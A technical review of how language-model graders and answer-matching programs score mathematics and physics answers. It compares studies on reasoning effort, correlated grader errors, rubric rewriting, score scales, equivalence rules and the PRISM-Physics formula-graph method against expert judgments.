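In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, high reasoning effort changed each grader's accuracy by at most half a point over all nine sets. It tripled the amount of reasoning Gemini generated and doubled Gemini's cost, and it raised Luna's cost by 25%.

All three models already reasoned at their default settings, so this doesn't mean that reasoning is useless for grading. On Trojan-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded far worse with hidden reasoning off, and written reasoning nearly halved its error on school physics questions. Some reasoning seems to help a great deal in grading technical answers, but more than the default amount has shown little benefit. However, grading against the chemistry criteria mostly involves checking whether an answer contains a particular point, and extra reasoning might help more with a long proof.

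More expensive models also brought little improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three graders with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compared both groups with Jev, a very cheap model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. Each group had 27 comparisons with Jev, one for each grader on each set. The inexpensive graders were significantly better than Jev in four and significantly worse in four, while the expensive ones were significantly better in four and significantly worse in two. Terra's run cost about eight times as much as Luna's. But the Gemini and DeepSeek models in the expensive group are older than the ones they replaced, and none of the three expensive models is its company's flagship.

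Combining different models may also help less than it seems, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. On the seven sets with graded scales, none of which is technical, 96% of the inexpensive graders' verdicts on Jev's most confident errors repeated its wrong answer. About 50% would have done so if their errors had been independent. On the chemistry answers, the median verdict of the three graders was 2.8 points less accurate than Jev alone.

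Peng and colleagues describe their graders as much less alike. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two graders' errors was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. Those figures still suggest shared mistakes, because if two graders each got about 8% of verdicts wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the criteria that either misjudged.

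### Clearer to the graders, but no closer to people

If several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and clarifying it might help them agree with each other. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether this would also help them agree with people. They used news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue, but no technical solutions, so the results are only suggestive for proofs and exams.

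They split each rubric into separate criteria and had five AI graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge a sample of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed most. It was given the disputed texts and the graders' reasons but no human scores. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.

On the summaries, the graders' agreement with one another rose from 0.577 to 0.646 in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two raters. Agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error. Rewriting the random criteria left the graders' agreement with one another almost unchanged, while agreement with the experts was 0.516. On the medical conversations and the dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed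 clearly.

An invented example from mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose experts give a proof with one unproved lemma 5 points out of 7. The rubric's only guidance is that "a minor gap" loses few points, and three graders give the proof 3, 5 and 6. An editor who can't see the experts' scores adds a rule that an unproved lemma is a major gap. All three graders now give the proof a 3, so they agree perfectly, but their average has dropped from a third of a point below the expert score to 2 points below it.

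Han and Kim suggest using the graders' disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. Rewording a criterion based only on the graders' opinions can settle its meaning the wrong way. In RefGrader, Gemini derived the rubrics from reference solutions, which gave the grader new information about the problem. This helps explain why those AI-written rubrics worked. The marking schemes in ProofBench also added information, whereas switching between two detailed rubrics in QEDBench changed little.

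### Does a scale from 0 to 5 work best?

Changing a scale's range can alter scores even when the criteria stay the same. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came equally from six benchmarks, none of which consists of technical solutions. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average.

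| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six tasks. Of the two tasks that Li and colleagues class as objective, it came first on toxic language, but on sentence similarity the 0–100 scale had the highest correlation and the smallest average error.

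Each task has only 25 items, so most of these differences could be chance, including the one for sentence similarity. The overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is very small. The low correlations in the lower half of the table don't always mean larger errors. On the 0–5 scale, the average error was 10% of the range for both news summaries and sentence similarity, although the correlation was 0.582 for summaries and 0.905 for similarity. The correlation for summaries was probably lower because they were closer together in quality.

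Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10. The study therefore tested how people and models respond to different ranges of numbers, and it can't show whether fewer possible scores make a grader more accurate. The students and the models also always used the same scale as each other, so the study didn't test converting scores between scales, which would be necessary if a grader scored olympiad proofs from 0 to 5 and the experts scored them from 0 to 7.

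## PRISM-Physics: rules for matching answers and steps

A grader that compares an answer with a reference needs a rule for what counts as a match. The rule determines whether a final answer means the same thing as the reference answer, or whether something in a student's derivation satisfies a step in the rubric. It can be a short program, a language model or a combination, and two reasonable rules can give the same answer different marks.

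### When two final answers count as the same

A typical matching program works in stages. The one in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes the last boxed expression in the answer and converts both that expression and the reference to a standard form. If they still differ, it compares them as numbers with a tolerance of one millionth, then checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. If the answer has no box, the program looks for a phrase such as "the final answer is". It never takes the last number in the text, because that number could match the reference by chance.

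Each row of the table shows a pair of answers on which two plausible rules disagree.

| Reference | Answer | A rule that accepts it | A rule that rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Compare the values | Compare the text |
| 6.7 | 6.69 | Allow rounding to one decimal place | Allow an error of one millionth |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Convert the units | Ignore the units |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Allow a relative error of 0.01% | Require whole numbers to be equal |
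| 0 if $m$ is odd, 1 if $m$ is even | 0 or 1 | Compare the values | Require the condition too |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 5 | Look for the reference among the answers | Reject extra solutions |

Most of these rules are in use. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and warns that this may mislabel some correct answers. The rounding example comes from a prompt for science olympiad problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) uses conflicting rules within one study. One matcher allows an error of one millionth and another allows 2%, so only the second would accept 9.81 for 9.8.

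Ignoring units can make a grader reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The program in *Entropy Regularization* removes units, so if the correct answer were 3 hours, it would reject 180 minutes but accept 3 minutes. This rarely matters in pure mathematics, but it would in physics.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four configurations of widely used matching programs. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Each program was scored only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the sets of rewrites differ, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. On the 15,704 rewrites that changed only spaces and punctuation, a simple text normaliser rejected 4.4%, and one configuration of Math-Verify, a popular open-source library, rejected 50.0%. Real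 answers contain such oddities less often, so these rates aren't estimates of how often the programs misgrade a model's answers.

One of the four programs also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which suits measured quantities but not counts. Once the reference answer reached 10,000, the program accepted every answer that was off by one. For example, it would accept 12,346 for a counting problem whose answer is 12,345.

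### Programs reject too much, and models may accept too much

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three matching programs on answers to mathematics problems. They judged the programs against GPT-4o, whose verdicts on 1,000 answers had agreed with human verdicts with a kappa of 0.93. Fewer than 1% of the answers the programs accepted were wrong, but the programs rejected about 14% of the correct answers, and 22% on one difficult set.

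A language model can recognise more equivalent forms, but it may also accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on MATH problems. A program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Other language models do far better, as the checks below show.

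Many systems therefore run a program first and ask a model to recheck only the answers the program rejects. In the study by Huang and colleagues, this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses the same order and tells the model that missing or extra solutions make an answer wrong. This instruction is useful because OpenAI's o3 gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025).

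Programs match answers less reliably outside mathematics, where answers take more varied forms. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted and found that a program based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a small model trained to match answers accepted 78.7%. The trained model helped particularly in physics and engineering. The sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so it can't show how many wrong answers the trained model would accept.

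### Short-answer graders checked against people

Luong and colleagues, who built ProofAutoGrader for proofs, also built AnswerAutoGrader for short answers. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt to find the final answer, ignore the reasoning, and try to prove the answer equal to the reference before rejecting it. For example, it should accept "all real numbers except −4" for $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$. It should also ignore the order of elements in a set and mark incomplete or unclear answers wrong.

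Luong and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

| Human verdict | Grader: incorrect | Grader: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 274 | 1 |
| Correct | 8 | 517 |

The two agreed on 98.9% of the solutions, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.98. ProofAutoGrader came nowhere near this on single proofs.

Matching was easier because Luong and colleagues had rewritten many of the problems so that each had one simple answer. One problem originally asked for all numbers with a certain property, and the answer was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such numbers there are from 2 to 2,000, which is 1,009. Another problem's original answer, shown in the table above, depends on whether $m$ is odd or even. The new version asks for a sum over many values of $m$, so the answer is a single number and a solver can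 no longer leave out the condition. The same grader could do worse on problems that haven't been rewritten this way.

Whole-number answers are easy for a recent model to match. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-5 agreed with a fixed rule on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. GPT-5 accepted an answer that the rule rejected in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of the answers to these questions, probably the hardest to match, because the rule couldn't find a final answer in them.

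Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that even a small model can match answers well. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is much like Cohen's kappa. On hard MATH problems, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 against Math-Verify's verdicts. DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times as large, scored 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. The high scores suggest that Math-Verify rejected few correct answers here, despite its trouble with Xin's rewrites.

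Chandak and colleagues also used science and general-knowledge questions whose answers are often in words. Larger models given a reference answer agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. The graders used the same reference answers, so a mistake in one would lead both the graders and the models to grade wrongly. The researchers kept only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half. They didn't test whether the models would wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of guesses.

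### A solution as a graph of formulas

Matching steps is harder, because a student may write the formulas in another order, combine two of them or leave some out. In *PRISM-Physics*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a program that allows for these differences without using a language model to judge the student's answer. The problems come from a collection of physics PhD qualifying exam questions.

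A language model prepares each problem by picking out the key formulas in the reference solution and recording which earlier formulas each one depends on. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a set of formulas joined by arrows that never form a loop. Every formula must lead to a final answer.

To grade an answer, the program extracts its formulas and compares each of them with each formula in the graph. This requires more than comparing values. Coulomb's law, for example, can be written as $F = kQq/r^2$ or as $F = Qq/(4\pi\varepsilon_0 r^2)$. The program tests two equations as follows:

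1. It replaces constants and units with standard forms, so that $k$ becomes $1/(4\pi\varepsilon_0)$ and 50 Hz becomes 50 s⁻¹.
2. It picks one variable at random as the unknown and gives the others random values between 2 and 20.
3. It solves both equations for the unknown and compares the solutions, allowing a relative difference of one millionth.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 40 times. The equations match if at least ten trials give usable solutions and none of them disagree.

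The random values are positive because most quantities in physics problems are. With a negative value of $a$, the program could wrongly reject $a\sqrt{a}$ as a match for $\sqrt{a^3}$.

The program then gives credit for every matched formula and for every formula it depends on, directly or indirectly. If $M$ is the set of matched formulas, $\mathrm{Anc}(M)$ the formulas they depend on, and $F$ all the formulas in the graph, the score is

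$$S = \frac{|M \cup \mathrm{Anc}(M)|}{|F|}$$

### Credit for a skipped line

Suppose a block of mass $m$ slides down a rough slope inclined at an angle $\theta$, and a student has to find its acceleration $a$. The coefficient of friction is $\mu$, the normal force on the block is $N$, and the friction force is $f$. The reference solution has four formulas.

| Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. $N = mg\cos\theta$ | – |
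| 2. $f = \mu mg\cos\theta$ | 1 |
| 3. $ma = mg\sin\theta - f$ | – |
| 4. $a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$ | 2 and 3 |

The next table compares PRISM-Physics with a rule that requires every line and a rule that gives credit for everything up to the last matched line.

| Correct formulas in the answer | Every line required | All earlier lines credited | PRISM-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
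| 2 only | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 only | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 only | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The student in the first row skipped the friction formula but must have used it to get the acceleration. If every line is required, that student loses a quarter of the marks, while PRISM-Physics gives full marks. The student in the third row wrote down Newton's second law but never worked out the friction. Crediting all earlier lines gives this student 75%, although the answer shows no knowledge of formulas 1 and 2.

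The last row shows a weakness of PRISM-Physics. A correct final answer earns full marks even if the working is missing or wrong, so a student whose two sign errors cancel out loses no marks. This is deliberate, as the prompt used to build the graphs includes the rule that a correct final answer to a question should earn full credit. PRISM-Physics therefore can't detect right answers that come from bad reasoning, though catching them is one of the main reasons to grade the working. Wrong formulas don't lose marks either, because the program only checks for matches. A student could write down two different accelerations and get full marks if either was right.

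In a full example published with the benchmark, the problem gives an electric field proportional to $e^{-br}/r$ and asks first for the charge density and then for the total charge $Q$, which is zero. The graph has 24 formulas, and $Q = 0$ depends on all the others. Under the scoring rule, a student who wrote only "$Q = 0$" would therefore get full marks for both parts. The formatting instructions even give the answer as $Q = 0$.

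The reference solution in this example also contains a mistake. It starts with the stated field but switches partway to the result for a field proportional to $e^{-br}/r^2$, so a student who found the correct charge density wouldn't match the reference. A language model checks each stage of preparing the problems, but it evidently missed this mistake. Formula matching can't catch such mistakes, because it tests only whether the student's formulas agree with the reference.

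### How closely the scores match experts

Zhao and colleagues compared scores from three methods with expert scores on DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems, ten from each of seven fields. Two experts scored each solution, and a third settled large differences. The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau-b, a version of the rank correlation used for ProofBench that allows for ties.

| Method | Kendall's tau-b |
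|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 0.346 |
| AI grader giving only 0 or 1 | 0.294 |
| AI grader scoring separate steps | 0.213 |

The sample is too small to support Zhao and colleagues' claim that PRISM-Physics is clearly superior. Their significance tests show that each correlation is above zero but don't compare the correlations with each other. Those tests imply standard errors of about 0.09 for PRISM-Physics and 0.11 for the 0-or-1 grader, both larger than the 0.05 difference between the two graders' correlations.

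The 0-or-1 grader was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't rank solutions it gave the same score. If it passed a quarter of the solutions and the experts gave every solution a different score, its tau-b couldn't exceed about 0.6, even with perfect verdicts. A fairer comparison would be with a recent model that uses a marking scheme and gives partial credit, as in ProofBench.

None of the three methods came close to the experts' ranking. If there were no ties, a tau-b of 0.346 would mean that PRISM-Physics and the experts ordered about two thirds of the pairs of solutions the same way, compared with half by chance. Some of the shortfall could come from the expert scores, since Zhao and colleagues don't report how closely the two experts agreed. Some comes from the matching program, which sometimes misreads the code for integrals and vectors, can't grade answers in words, and misses formulas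 that are equivalent only in the context of the problem.

### Asking a model which step meets the rubric

A language model can match steps that a program can't read. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used one to train other models in mathematics. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each problem by comparing correct and incorrect solutions. Each rubric lists steps the solution should contain, mistakes to avoid and, sometimes, a clever approach that earns a bonus. The grader, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether the solution meets each item and which numbered step the item refers to.

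Two of the authors checked 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. They agreed with the grader on whether the solution met an item 89.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. When both they and the grader named a particular step, they agreed on the step 80.7% of the time. The solutions were probably short, since those on the study's hardest test set averaged only 3.6 steps. Agreement on the step could well be lower for a long derivation. Xie and colleagues don't report how closely the two raters agreed with each other, and both raters, as authors, knew what the grader was meant to do.

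Randomness explains little of the disagreement. When the grader marked ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time.

According to the grader, solutions with correct final answers contained 74.2% of the expected steps, compared with 24.7% for other solutions. Under a rule that required every step, an average correct solution would lose about a quarter of its step marks. Some of the missing steps may be lines the solver skipped, while others may reflect a different method, real gaps or grading mistakes.

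### A valid method that the reference doesn't contain

One published rubric shows what happens when a solver uses an unexpected method. The problem is to find $xy + 1/(xy)$, given $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$. The rubric's solution is to multiply the two equations, expand the product to get $xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12$, and subtract 2 to get 10.

A student could instead eliminate $y$, which gives $4x^2 - 12x + 3 = 0$. Solving this leads to $xy = 5 + 2\sqrt6$ or $5 - 2\sqrt6$. Each is the reciprocal of the other, so the sum is 10 either way. This solution is complete, but the student never multiplied the equations or expanded the product. Under a fixed rule, the student would lose the marks for those steps, and would also miss the rubric's bonus, which is only for solvers who avoid finding $x$ or $y$.

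PRISM-Physics would give this student full marks because the final answer matches. An expert would probably also give substantial credit to a student who reached the same quadratic equation but made a slip in solving it and got the wrong answer. PRISM-Physics would give that student none, because none of the student's formulas appear in the reference. It gives credit for skipped lines only if the student later writes a formula that matches the reference.

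A flexible rule, like the flexible instructions on ProofBench, gives credit for any valid equivalent of a step, which could treat both students fairly. But the grader then has to judge the new method with little help from the reference, and it may accept an invalid one. It may also ignore the rule, as the grader in the Princeton course sometimes did.

How much this matters depends on how often solvers depart from the reference method. Luong and colleagues say that olympiad solutions rarely fall completely outside the marking scheme, which usually covers the one or two most common approaches. In RealMath-Eval, such solutions caused none of Gemini's serious disagreements with the experts. Both observations are about people solving fairly standard kinds of problems, and language models may use unusual methods more often.

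Using several reference solutions reduces the problem. RefGrader picks the reference closest to the student's method. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 compare several solutions before writing each rubric, but they acknowledge that the rubrics may still favour the methods GPT-5 tends to use.

For some questions, no list of reference answers could be complete. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for any graph containing a cycle (a path that returns to its starting point). Infinitely many graphs are correct, and checking whether the student's graph has a cycle is much easier than comparing it with a reference.
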